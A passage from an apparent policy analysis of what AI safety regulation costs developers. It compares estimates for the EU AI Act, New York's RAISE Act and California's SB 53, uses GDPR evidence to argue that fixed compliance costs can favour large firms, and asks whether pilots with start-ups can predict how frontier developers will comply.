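Estimates for frontier developers are fewer and rougher. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) put the cost of complying with an early draft of the EU's rules for general-purpose models at 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment needed to build one. It assumed San Francisco salaries, five people working full-time for three months and a second outside evaluation after a failed first one. Those assumptions were cautious for 2023, but the listed costs cover evaluations, documentation and quality management, and leave out protecting the model against theft, which the final Code of Practice requires. The code gives no cost estimate and, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, says only that work on systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources".

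Rinehart (2025, *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*) asked several language models to read the bill for New York's RAISE Act and estimate how many hours compliance would take. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $200 an hour, the first year would cost at most $562,000, or about 0.1% of revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million threshold.

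Rinehart presents the wide range as a sign of how uncertain the law's cost is, but it may result more from the method. A language model produced the estimate without records of how long such work takes. The estimate also counts only staff hours, which leaves out computing, outside auditors' fees and delayed releases. And it is for a June 2025 draft, which the state amended before the final version became law in March 2026.

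There doesn't seem to be a comparable estimate for California's SB 53. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a separately proposed state commission to oversee frontier developers would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, generally covered by fees and penalties on companies. If the commission cost $30 million a year and six developers split the bill equally, each would pay $5 million a year for supervision alone, about nine times the highest estimate for RAISE.

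None of these estimates comes from a developer's accounts. The largest costs are probably security, evaluations of each new model, and delays when a test goes badly. Developers have little reason to publish these figures, but regulators could ask for them in confidence and release only ranges.

### When the same rule helps large firms

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, shows how a rule can hurt small firms and help large ones. Surveys of compliance spending are nearly useless for measuring the difference between them. Renda and colleagues list one survey in which nine out of ten small and medium-sized firms spent €5,000, and another in which 74% of them spent more than $100,000. They also use a consultancy's estimate of £300 to £450 per employee, which treats cost as proportional to firm size and so can't show any fixed cost.

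Websites' behaviour provides stronger evidence. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked how more than 27,000 popular sites used outside suppliers of advertising, analytics and similar services. A week after the GDPR took effect, their use of these suppliers for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. Sites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, and suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained relative share.

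The overall changes faded by the end of 2018, although they lasted longer in advertising. The researchers measured which suppliers websites chose, not what compliance cost, so small suppliers may have lost customers because websites trusted big names more. Either way, a trial limited to small suppliers would have recorded lost customers, and applying that result to Google would have predicted a fall in its market share when its share rose.

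A safety rule could have the same effect in AI. If hospitals preferred suppliers whose models had passed an expensive audit, a large developer might profit from an audit requirement it could already afford to meet.

### What compliance capacity consists of

Money buys only some of what a company needs to comply. The most obvious requirement is legal staff. Start-ups rely more on outside lawyers, and the FCA's sandbox showed that founders who know the law gain less from a regulator's help.

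A company also needs people who can test its system. A start-up can usually check its own product for a narrow use, but few start-ups could design a test of whether a system would help someone make biological weapons.

A start-up that rents a model usually has no access to the model itself or its training records, and such access is hard to buy. Downloadable weights provide the model but not the records. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) reports that companies with high-risk systems have particular difficulty getting compliance information when they work with open-source models. If start-ups in a pilot fail to document training data, the reason may therefore be that they could not get the information, which a frontier developer would have on file.

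Frontier developers also have bargaining power with the regulator, partly because they know more. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as relying on these companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. This is a sensible response to the government's shortage of expertise, but a developer that chooses which tests to run can make a weak practice look adequate to an official who doesn't know which tests are missing.

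Developers can also influence a rule before it becomes law. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 omits several duties from an earlier bill that the governor had vetoed, including yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. Some of the most expensive duties were therefore dropped before anyone could measure their cost.

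A start-up in a sandbox mostly has to accept the rule as it is, so a regulator that uses its experience to predict a frontier developer's response has to allow for the chance that the developer will get the rule changed. Small firms can also lobby, mostly through trade groups, and large developers don't always ask for weaker rules, as Anthropic's support for a lower computing threshold shows.

### Two inferences about cost

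If a small firm can complete the fixed paperwork a rule requires, a frontier developer usually can too, although a large company may need longer to collect the answers from many teams.

A pilot on small firms can't test duties that those firms don't have. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists some of these under SB 53, such as securing the weights of unreleased models and governing how a developer's own staff use them. A start-up that rents a model does neither, so a regulator can't use its clean compliance record to judge whether a frontier developer can keep its weights from a foreign intelligence service.

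It can also fail for a duty both companies have, if the cost grows with use. Suppose a person must check every answer an AI system gives, at €1 an answer. A start-up with 1,000 answers a day and €2 million in annual revenue would pay €365,000 a year, which is painful but possible. A developer with a billion answers a day and €20 billion in annual revenue would pay €365 billion a year, about 18 times its revenue.

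A rule that is too expensive for small firms may still be affordable for frontier developers if its cost is mostly fixed. The €319,000 that alarmed DIGITALEUROPE could bankrupt a start-up, but it is 0.06% of revenue for a company that earns €500 million. A high cost in a pilot may justify giving small firms templates, shared testing services or an exemption, but it is a poor reason to drop the rule for frontier developers.

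AI may also reduce the fixed cost of compliance. LawAI's *Automated Compliance* (2026) expects AI to make some compliance tasks cheaper, and suggests that lawmakers could use "automatability triggers", which delay a rule until AI tools can automate compliance with it. This could work well for a rule whose paperwork would otherwise ruin small firms, but for frontier developers it would postpone a safety rule to save them a negligible cost.
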